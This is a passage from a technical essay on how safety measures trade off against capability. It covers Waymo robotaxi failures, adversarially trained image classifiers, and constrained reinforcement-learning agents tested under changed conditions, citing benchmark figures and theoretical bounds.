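The blackout supports this explanation well. The confirmation check dated from when the fleet was smaller, and Waymo concedes that it needed refining for the current scale. The cars crossed most dark signals, and the remedy required no new sensors or scientific advance. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking to address. The city's evidence about the ambulance makes that hard to accept in full, but the company may still be right that the cause was easy to fix. Another outage of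 similar size would properly test that claim.

The evidence from construction zones is weaker. Waymo took corrective measures after the Phoenix incidents in April, but seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in May. Waymo then updated the software of its whole driverless freeway fleet, but three cars entered another closure in November. The DMV regarded this as a recurring problem that the earlier measures had not solved. But the recall report lists 13 incursions in just over five weeks of spring, while the only dated incursion that the DMV cited in November involved three cars. The update may therefore have made such events much rarer without ending them. Waymo has not published the data needed to check this, which would be the number of freeway miles the cars drove, or preferably the number of construction zones they passed, before and after the update.

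Even if an engineering gap explains a loss, the tradeoff can still get steeper under shift, because the tradeoff concerns how large the loss is at a given moment. Each of these gaps was invisible or minor in ordinary traffic and became serious when conditions changed, because Waymo had gathered most of its experience in ordinary traffic. An update can reduce the losses in the next blackout, but on the evening itself the company had only its existing software and staff. It could let cars wait, let them proceed without confirmation or take them off the road. A city deciding how far to rely on robotaxis in an emergency has to judge them by the options the operator would have that day.

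## Image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attack

Image classifiers assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as cat or truck. Outsiders can compare a classifier that has a safety measure directly with one that lacks it, which they cannot do for Waymo's cars. Researchers have trained hundreds of classifiers to withstand pictures deliberately altered to fool them, and for most of these, somebody has also trained a network of the same or a similar design in the ordinary way. The difference in accuracy between the two is the capability lost to the safety measure.

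### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A neural network that labels photographs accurately can mislabel one when someone changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. An attacker who has the network's parameters can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the error, then change them all at once.

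*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard definitions. For an image x with correct label y, an attack succeeds if it finds a permitted change δ that makes the classifier give x + δ any label other than y. Normally, any change up to a fixed size, the perturbation radius ε, is permitted. Size can be measured as the largest change to any single colour value (ℓ∞) or as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ℓ2). Under ℓ∞, a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 8.

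In this section, capability means clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Safety means robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Conditions are normal when the photographs and attacks are of the kinds that the developers used in training.

Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers run attacks and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. This gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where others failed. Many published defences looked strong until someone tested them with better attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, therefore tests every entry with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones.

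The most successful defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. As a formula, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max L(f_θ(xᵢ′), yᵢ), where each xᵢ′ lies within ε of xᵢ.

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier f_θ is, and n is the number of training images. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the developer solves the outer minimization. In practice, training alternates between the two. Wang and Liu (2025) follow the usual method in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. The computer first alters each training image in ten steps of 2/255, each of which increases the loss, while keeping the total change within 8/255. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats the process with the next batch. This takes much more computation than ordinary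 training and usually lowers clean accuracy.

### A toy model of the tradeoff

The best-known explanation for the lower clean accuracy is a toy model by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The task is to guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.
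- A large number d of weak features each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is tiny.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each feature points to the right label only 51% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points to the right label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will produce a classifier that relies on this average.

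If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, moving each weak feature that far towards the wrong label shifts their average from 0.03 on the right side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Compromises between these two classifiers do badly. In 5% of clean inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and conflicts with the weak ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, while the reliable feature points to the right one in 95% of inputs. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from those in clean data, so it again follows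 the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy on these inputs therefore contributes at most 0.95 × 1/5, or 19%, to the total. In the remaining 5% of inputs, both kinds of feature are wrong, and the classifier could get more of these right only by making more errors elsewhere.

If p is the accuracy of the reliable feature and δ is the error rate on clean inputs, the general limit is

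robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p),

which equals 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 95% can reach 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved the limit for every possible classifier. Extra training data cannot remove it, since it follows from how the features and labels are distributed.

The loss also depends on the strength of the attack. If the attacker could move each feature by only 0.01, the average would still point to the right label 97.7% of the time, so requiring 95% robust accuracy would not lower clean accuracy. If the attacker can move each feature by 0.06, the same requirement lowers clean accuracy by almost 5 percentage points.

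In experiments with real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits. With more training images, the advantage shrank and then reversed. A researcher who used only small training sets might therefore have reported a negative alignment tax.

### The loss of accuracy in normal conditions

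Papers on new defences generally report the robust model's clean accuracy but not what the same network achieves without the defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) supplied the missing figure for 186 models published between 2018 and 2024 and listed in the RobustBench ranking. For 184 of them, he found the published accuracy of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

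| Images and attack | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched ordinary model | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

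These losses are substantial, even though the test photographs are similar to those used in training and nobody is attacking the classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a gap of 7.6 points means the error rate rises from about 5% to 12.5%. The hypothesis that safety reduces capability only slightly in normal conditions therefore fails for these classifiers.

The gap also varies with the threat and the task. It is smallest under the weaker threat, which limits the ℓ2 size of the change to 0.5. An attacker who moves all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times that limit. With the attack held at 8/255, going from 10 categories to 100 roughly doubles the gap. A plausible reason is that finer categories, such as oak and maple, lie closer together, so a small change is more likely to move an image across the boundary between them.

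Bunzel's matching is imperfect. In 94 cases, all on CIFAR, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so he used a related one. He compared a popular large network, WideResNet-70-16, with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which probably understates the loss. One robust model beat the smaller network by 0.17 points. On CIFAR-100 the use of related architectures seems to overstate the loss, since the exact matches give a smaller gap, although there are only ten of them. The ordinary accuracies come from different papers with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, which tends to raise their clean accuracy. These problems affect the size of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain why it is negative on average for all four combinations of images and attack.

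Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack with a radius of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because it changes images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all the altered ones. If real attackers must make smaller changes to avoid detection, developers could train against a smaller radius and lose less accuracy.

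### The last gains in robustness are the most expensive

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) shows how much less the classifiers would lose. Hou and Liu trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times, using a different attack radius each time, and then attacked all five versions at a radius of 8/255. The last column divides the clean accuracy lost at each step by the robust accuracy gained.

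| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Clean points lost per robust point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1% | 0.0% | – |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% | 0.10 |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 28.7% | 0.24 |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% | 0.33 |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% | 0.68 |

The first 20 points of robustness reduced clean accuracy by 2 points, and the last 6.5 reduced it by 4.4. The accuracy lost per point of robustness grew almost sevenfold, from 0.1 to 0.68 points. In a larger network it grew from 0.05 to 0.85, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 0.02 to 1.2. On CIFAR-100, the loss was high from the start and did not rise steadily, with successive figures of 1.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 for the 18-layer network.

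Training a classifier to resist attack can also leave its clean accuracy almost unchanged. Hou and Liu trained a classifier of news articles against an attack that swaps words for similar ones. Training against the strongest version lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.1% and raised accuracy under that attack from 7.9% to 23.3%.

Training beyond the usual radius can reduce clean accuracy far more than it improves robustness. Wang and Liu examined an option to increase the radius late in training, for instance to 10/255, in ReBAT, a 2023 method designed to keep the network and its simulated attacker evenly matched. On CIFAR-10, the option cut clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack, still at 8/255, from 50.7% to 50.9%. That is a loss of about 24 points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness gained. The ratio is unreliable because the gain is only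 0.2 points, and the versions saved at the end of training give a ratio of about 8. Both ratios are many times the highest in the table above, and Wang and Liu advise against using the option by default.

Hou and Liu's network takes the expected attack radius as an extra input. With that input set to 8/255, it reached 87.4% clean accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of the conventional model trained at 8/255, so part of the loss in the table was avoidable.

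When the same network is set to expect no attack, its clean accuracy rises to 93.9%, only about a point below ordinary training. But in that setting, its robust accuracy against an attack at 8/255 is 11.7%. The user therefore has to know in advance what attack to expect, and Hou and Liu leave detecting it to future work. The method was also weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where the larger version reached 21.8% at 8/255 even with the correct setting, compared with 39.6% for a conventional network trained at that radius.

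### When the images or the attacks change

A developer who misjudges the attacker's strength loses accuracy whether the guess is too low or too high. In Hou and Liu's experiment, the network trained against attacks of size 1/255 had 86.8% accuracy against those attacks but 20.5% against attacks of size 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 was safer against strong attacks but had 80.3% accuracy at 1/255, 6.5 points below the network trained at that size.

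*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied such mismatches on a much larger scale, testing 706 robust classifiers under 23 changes to the images and six changes to the attack. The image changes included fog, snow, blur, camera noise and photographs from other collections, with the attack kept the same as in training. In the six attack tests, the photographs stayed the same, but the attacker used a larger radius, a different measure of size, or methods such as shifting colours and bending the picture.

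| Training of the robust models | Robust accuracy lost when images change | Robust accuracy lost when the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points |

Some falls were much larger than the averages. The ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 lost 30 points under fog and 32 under changes in contrast. One training method lost 46 points under a common type of random noise, although the average loss under that noise was 9.

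Part of the decline in robust accuracy occurs because changes such as fog make pictures harder to recognise even without an attack. A picture that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as a failure with one. The figures for individual models can be used to roughly separate this effect from weaker protection against attacks. When the images were changed, the model with the highest robust accuracy in normal conditions fell from 93.2% to 76.0% in clean accuracy and from 70.7% to 44.4% in robust accuracy. The share of its correct answers that survived an attack therefore fell from 76% to 58%, which means its protection had weakened too.

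Li and colleagues also found that the most robust models lost the most. Averaged over both kinds of change, the top model lost about 30 points of robust accuracy, and the lowest-ranked of the 20 they list lost 18. They interpret this as diminishing returns. However, the two models' proportional losses were about the same, since each kept a little under 60% of its robust accuracy. The top model's lead shrank from 27 points to 15.

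This is fading protection, and safety declined more than capability. OODRobustBench cannot show whether the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also grows under shift, because all 706 of its models are robust. Answering that would require testing ordinary models on the same altered pictures.

Other studies report mixed results. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which covers 55 ImageNet models, reports an inherent tradeoff between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes when the architecture stays the same. This suggests that making a model resist attacks lowers its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, though not necessarily by more than on familiar ones. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that training against attacks improved the performance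 of bird sound classifiers under shift.

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) measured the loss of clean accuracy on pairs of categories that the model had never seen in training and had to learn from a few labelled examples. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% on one set of images and from 77.4% to 67.0% on another, while robust accuracy rose by 39 and 25 points respectively. Results varied by 3 to 6 points between runs, so the smaller loss may be partly due to chance. The experiment has no matching figures for familiar categories, so it is unclear whether novelty made the loss larger.

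Changed conditions can also change the kind of mistake a system makes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests adversarial patches, patterns that an attacker places in a scene, on systems that locate objects in images. On Waymo driving images, which were not used to design the patches, attacks succeeded more often against some systems and less often against others. Several systems that had mostly failed by missing objects now more often put them in the wrong place or took them for something else, errors that the rest of a driving system cannot detect. For one model, the rate of missed objects fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, while its overall failure rate fell much less. The experiment does not measure how much capability systems lose when they are defended against attacks, but it shows a weakness of robust accuracy as a measure of safety, which is that it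 counts every kind of failure alike.

### Whether the tradeoff is unavoidable

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is a property of the task or comes from limited data, networks and training methods.

Kumano supports the first view with a proof that the tradeoff can persist with unlimited data. His tasks involve two classes whose features follow normal distributions, and a small example shows why robustness reduces accuracy there. Suppose one measurement averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either measurement alone would give 84% accuracy. The best possible classifier for clean data multiplies the second by ten to put both on the same scale, adds the two, and gets 92.1%.

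That multiplication also magnifies any tampering with the second measurement. Kumano's formula for the best classifier under attack gives feature i the weight

wᵢ = μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ),

where μᵢ is its mean, λᵢ is its variance, and τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack radius. A larger τ reduces the weight of features whose variance is small. For an attack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, the ordinary classifier falls to 49.7%, no better than a coin toss. The best robust classifier reaches 79.5%, but its clean accuracy is 85.4%, a loss of 6.7 points. More data could not help, because both classifiers already use the exact distributions.

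*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for losses that are linear in the features. In that setting, the tradeoff comes entirely from features that are useful but easy to manipulate, and would disappear without them. The open problem is to identify these features and find robust ones that are equally informative. Tsipras and colleagues concede that a classifier may be both accurate and robust on real photographs, as human vision suggests, though the assumptions of their toy model rule this out.

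The case for the second view is that the classifiers are too simple. The computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran argued that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so a richer class of classifiers could avoid the loss. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) makes this idea precise. For data with two classes, it compares the boundary drawn by the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on clean data, with the boundary drawn by the best classifier under attacks of radius ε. If a classifier may draw any boundary and the data meet certain regularity conditions, the two boundaries lie at most a constant times ε apart, or a constant times √ε where the Bayes boundary has corners.

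Tsipras and colleagues' theorem about the toy model covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. Its apparent conflict with these results comes mostly from the size of the attack. In the toy model the attacker can move the weak features far enough to make one class look like the other, whereas the geometric theorem is most informative when ε is small. The example with two measurements is consistent with both. Its best robust classifier lost 6.7 points of clean accuracy at a radius of 0.2, but would lose only about 0.03 points at a radius of 0.01. Tradeoffs can therefore be intrinsic and still negligible for weak attacks.

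The theorem offers limited reassurance about real photographs. It restricts how far the boundary moves, but the number of extra errors also depends on how many images lie close to the boundary. Proving that a good boundary exists is also not evidence that anyone can find it with the available data. The finite-data version of the theorem requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of input values. Taken literally for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits, while the training set has 50,000 images. That many examples would be sufficient but may not be necessary, and real photographs vary much less than arbitrary grids of pixels.

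Results from the past few years suggest that a fair part of the measured loss was avoidable. Bunzel found that the mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Wang and Liu improved both clean accuracy and robustness by changing the training objective. They found that networks already respond very little to the attacks that defeat them, and argue that reducing the response further puts the decision boundary in the wrong place. Letting the response grow smoothly with the size of the change to the image raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 48.0%. But the ten most robust models in each of Bunzel's four groups still trail the median ordinary model by an average of 4.6 to 15.1 points, depending on the group.

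Hybrid classifiers, which combine the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, have come closest to matching the clean accuracy of ordinary models on CIFAR-10. One hybrid, MixedNUTS, has a clean accuracy of 95.2%, which is 4.3 points below the best ordinary model of any design. The average robust model is 12 points below. An earlier hybrid with the same lead author came first in Li and colleagues' ranking under changed conditions. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% on familiar images and 79.0% on altered ones, the highest figures among the 20 models listed. Attack tests give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so an attack designed for hybrids might lower its robust scores. Even in the published results, its robust accuracy fell from 69.5% in normal conditions to an average of 45.0% when the images or the attacks changed.

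## Reinforcement-learning agents with safety constraints when the environment changes

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Unlike an image classifier's labels, its actions affect what it encounters next, so a small change in its surroundings can alter everything that follows. Researchers train most of these agents in simulators, then run them in other simulators or on real machines. Capability here means return, the total reward an agent collects during an episode. Safety means keeping some measure of harm, such as collisions or dangerous blood sugar levels, below a limit.

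### Putting a limit and a price on harm

A Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions and the probabilities P with which each action leads from one state to the next. A policy π tells the agent how likely it should be to take each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second score that counts harm. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, write the problem as

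maximise J_P(π) subject to C_P(π) ≤ d,

where J_P(π) is the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over all time steps t, and C_P(π) is the expected sum of γᵗcₜ. The agent receives reward rₜ and causes harm cₜ at step t, and d is the harm allowed. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards and harms count for less. Papers in this field call cₜ a "cost", but it measures harm and is not the safety cost.

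The expected return J and the expected cost C both depend on the environment's transition probabilities P. If the environment changes, an unchanged policy that used to keep C within the limit d may start to exceed it. The limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so some episodes may cause much more harm than d.

A common training method puts a price λ on harm, called the Lagrange multiplier, and has the agent maximise

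L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The training program raises λ, the penalty per unit of harm, when the agent's average harm exceeds the limit d. It lowers λ, though never below zero, when harm is below d. If the agent would stay within the limit without a penalty, λ falls to zero. Otherwise, λ should settle at the return lost for each unit by which d is lowered. If λ settles at 20, for example, lowering d by 0.1 would reduce the return by about 2.

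### A path along a cliff

Suppose an agent must walk past a cliff. The short path takes 10 steps along the edge, and at each step the agent slips off with probability p. A detour takes 16 steps and is safe. The safety constraint is that the agent falls on at most 5% of its journeys.

The risk of the short path is R = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. When R is above 5%, the best policy takes the short path with probability 0.05/R and the long path otherwise. Based on the planned length of each path, the agent walks an average of 6(1 − 0.05/R) more steps than if it always took the short path, which is 6/R extra steps per unit of risk removed.

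| Slip probability per step | Risk on the short path | Journeys by the short path | Average extra steps | Price (steps per unit of risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 52% | 2.9 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 12% | 5.3 | 15 |

One unit of risk is a certain fall, so a price of 63 means 0.63 steps for each percentage point.

Between the last two rows, the total loss nearly doubles, although the loss per percentage point of risk removed falls by three quarters. Moving a journey from the edge to the detour always adds six steps, but it removes four times as much risk when the edge is four times as dangerous. The total still rises because the agent has to remove 35 percentage points of risk instead of 4.6.

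The constraint's multiplier peaks just after the constraint starts to bind. It jumps from zero to 120 at a slip probability of about 0.0051, where the agent takes almost no extra steps. The multiplier then falls as the performance loss grows, so a researcher who watched only the multiplier would be most concerned when the loss was negligible.

These figures assume that the agent knows p and adapts to it, but most trained agents keep the same policy after training. An agent trained at a slip probability of 0.001 always takes the short path, so at 0.05 it loses no time but falls on 40% of its journeys. An agent trained at 0.05 stays within the limit in all three conditions, but it walks 5.3 unnecessary steps when the slip probability is 0.001. A change in the environment can therefore break safety limits or waste capability, depending on the training conditions.

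### Agents trained in one environment

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator of diabetes treatment to test agents that recommend insulin doses and meals. For each type of diabetes and age group, they trained eight constrained algorithms on one simulated patient, then tested them on nine others whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

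Capability was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index measured safety, giving extra weight to dangerously low readings. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets, with 83–89% of the time in range (the target was over 80%) and a risk index of 3.3–4.8 (the target was under 5). The eighth performed poorly on both the training patients and the new ones. On the new patients, no algorithm met either target. For the seven that had met both in training, time in range fell to 74–78% and the risk index rose to 5.7–6.6.

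Capability and safety fell together, as they did for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. But Kwon and colleagues did not test agents without a constraint, so their results do not show how much the constraint reduced control of blood glucose. They also did not train agents on the new patients, some of whom may simply be harder to treat.

More testing in the original simulator would not have revealed the problem. If an agent completes 100 simulated runs without a failure, a standard statistical bound gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3%. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) develops safety tests of this kind, which assume that the simulator matches reality exactly, and calculates how much confidence remains when it doesn't.

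### Training for a range of environments

Developers can prepare an agent for change by varying the simulator's physics during training, a method called domain randomisation. The limit on harm then usually applies to the average over all the simulated environments. Robust constrained training is stricter and requires the agent to respect the limit in the worst environment of a chosen set:

maximise min J_P(π) subject to max C_P(π) ≤ d, with the minimum and maximum taken over every P in the set.

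In the cliff example, limiting the average risk may not be enough. Suppose half of the training simulators have a slip probability of 0.001 and half have 0.01. The short path then has an average risk of 5.3%, so the agent can take it on 95% of journeys and stay within the 5% limit on average. If the real slip probability is 0.01, the agent will fall on 9.1% of journeys, nearly twice the limit. Robust training would hold the risk to 5%, but the agent would walk the 2.9 extra steps even if the real slip probability were 0.001.

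Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared such methods on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and walking on two or four legs. After training, they changed the pole's length, or the length or density of the robot's body. Their own method trains in one environment but treats each observed movement as if it could have been somewhat larger or smaller, and gives more weight to the worse outcomes.

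| Training method | Policies within the harm limit | Return relative to plain constrained training | Harm relative to plain constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain constrained | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Queeney and Benosman's robust method | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Against an adversary that sometimes picks harmful actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomisation of the property that later changed | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
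| Domain randomisation of a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The safer agents also earned higher returns in the changed environments. Domain randomisation helped a good deal or hardly at all, depending on which property the developers varied. There may still be a tradeoff between return and safety among the three successful methods, since the one with the highest return also caused the most harm.

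The table averages over all the test environments, so it doesn't show how quickly performance declines as the shift grows. *RobustRLlib* (2026) partly addresses this by sorting shifts into four levels. It finds that robust methods get higher returns than standard ones at every level, although returns fall for both as the shift grows. It compares returns without setting a limit on harm.

### How much return robust training gives up

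Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, report an experiment in which safety can reduce capability only slightly when conditions change. Their agents balance a pole on a cart and earn one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. During testing, the experimenters added small random errors to the result of each action. The limit on harm was 200.

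| Training method | Return under changed dynamics | Harm (limit 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain constrained | 495.2 | 294.6 |
| Robust constrained | 494.8 | 177.8 |
| An earlier robust method that searches for the best attainable return | 114.8 | 53.8 |

The plain constrained agent exceeded the limit by almost half, while the robust agent stayed within it and scored only 0.4 points lower. No agent can score more than 500, so the constraint lowers the best safe policy's score by at most about 5 points, or 1%. The tradeoff curve is therefore nearly flat at this limit, even with the disturbance. Balancing the pole is an easy task and the disturbance was small, so the tradeoff may be different in harder tasks.

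Total harm can be misleading, as the last row shows. That method had the lowest total because its training failed and the pole soon fell over. For each step survived, it caused 0.47 units of harm, compared with 0.36 for the robust agent.

In other experiments, robust agents had lower returns during training but higher returns after the environment changed. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this pattern for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All the methods stayed within the safety limit in training. Under altered dynamics, the robust agent stayed within the limit and had the highest return. The disturbance in this test was milder than the one in its training.

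*GzDRL* (2026) reports a similar reversal without a safety constraint. One version of a simulated drone learned to balance a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%, and another learned with fixed physics. The first averaged a lower reward in training (398 against 428) but scored higher when the physics varied in testing (643 against 440). Because the two versions trained under different conditions, their training scores don't cleanly measure how much caution reduced performance. Scores also varied widely between episodes.

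Most of these studies compare constrained agents only with each other, without the unconstrained agent needed to measure how much the constraints reduce return. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes one in a HalfCheetah experiment. Under uncertain dynamics, a robust agent not constrained by the energy limit scored highest but exceeded that limit. The constraint therefore reduced return, but the experiment does not show whether the reduction was larger than under normal dynamics.

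Ma and colleagues also built a small grid world much like the cliff. When every move worked as intended in training, an ordinary constrained agent learned the short path past the hazards. The robust agent learned the longer one, which stayed safe when the floor became slippery. In a second task, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. Both agents succeeded under normal gravity, but when gravity was 20% stronger, the robust agent broke the speed limit much less than the ordinary one.

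### How uncertainty could make safety more expensive

As and colleagues give a reason to expect larger losses when a simulator is a poor match for reality. They prove that

real harm ≤ average simulated harm + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average mismatch,

where the mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real results of the agent's actions, and L measures how strongly future harm depends on the current state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier in front of the mismatch is 99L. Small errors in the simulator can therefore matter a great deal, because their effects accumulate over many steps.

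Nobody can measure the mismatch between simulation and reality before the agent enters the real world. A method by As and colleagues estimates it by running several simulators with different physics and checking how much their predictions of the next state disagree. The method adds a penalty for disagreement to the harm score, which steers the agent away from situations that the simulators predict poorly. On two real robots, it respected the safety limits, and its return matched or exceeded that of ordinary domain randomisation.

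A larger penalty leaves fewer policies that satisfy the safety limit. As and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may avoid high-reward situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. The theorem that guarantees safety does not bound how much return the agent loses this way. The loss could therefore grow with uncertainty, but the robot experiments did not show this.

Robust training can also lose return by guarding against dangers that cannot occur together. Ma and colleagues construct an example with two states. The agent earns reward in one state, but the constraint requires it to spend a minimum amount of time in the other. Attempts to move there fail with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. The agent earns least if attempts usually succeed, and comes closest to breaking the constraint if they usually fail. The robust problem is solved using the worst failure rate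 for reward and the worst for the constraint, although a single environment can have only one failure rate.

This also makes it unreliable to train an agent with a fixed weight on safety. In an ordinary CMDP, an agent can mix policies and reduce harm first in the ways that lose the least return, so the return lost per unit of safety never falls as the limit tightens. In Ma and colleagues' example, it falls from 3 per unit of required time in the second state to 2 near the strictest attainable requirement. No single weight then leads training to the best policy for a requirement in between. For a required score of 0.1, their formulas give a best return of 1.73, while the calculation based on a weight gives 1.75. Their own illustration uses a requirement of 1, which is impossible to meet because the maximum is 0.22, but the gap also exists at attainable values such as 0.1.

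### When caution improves performance

Some agents become more capable when they are more cautious. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, changed a widely used algorithm so that it avoids unpredictable returns. Instead of the average return E[R], their agent maximises

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R],

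where a negative β makes variance count against a policy. With β = −0.2, for example, a policy with an average return of 10 and a variance of 25 is worth about 7.5. One with an average of 9 and a variance of 4 is worth 8.6, so the agent prefers it.

The agent collects parcels on a grid of 25 cells and delivers them to a fixed point. It trains with one pattern of parcel locations, and the experimenters then test it with eleven others. They measure how much it improves on the simple rule of always going for the most profitable parcel. For each new pattern, they compare the agent's improvement with that of an ordinary agent trained on that pattern.

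By this measure, an ordinary agent achieved 20% of the possible improvement on new patterns, and the risk-averse agent achieved up to 53%. The risk-averse agent also did better on the pattern used in training. Beyond a certain point, however, more caution made training unstable, and performance eventually collapsed.

This is possible because, as with negative alignment taxes, the original system was below the tradeoff curve. Enders and colleagues suggest that penalising variance makes learning more stable and so produces a better policy.

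Two other methods worked even better on new patterns. Replacing at least 40% of the training parcels with randomly placed ones achieved about 60–80% of the possible improvement, and rewarding the agent for keeping its actions varied achieved up to 60%. Heavy use of either method lowered performance on the original pattern. The experiment contradicts the idea that caution must reduce performance more when conditions change, but it has two weaknesses. The agents had no limit on harm, so "caution" meant only preferring less variable returns. Enders and colleagues also kept the best of three training runs for each setting, which hides the failed runs that became more common with strong risk aversion.

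### Filters that check each action

A safety filter changes a trained policy's actions when they look dangerous, without changing the policy itself. Kwon and colleagues added one to their diabetes agents. It forecasts how a patient's glucose would respond to the most likely doses, combined with different meals, and makes the agent less likely to choose those that would take glucose too low or too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the filter blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

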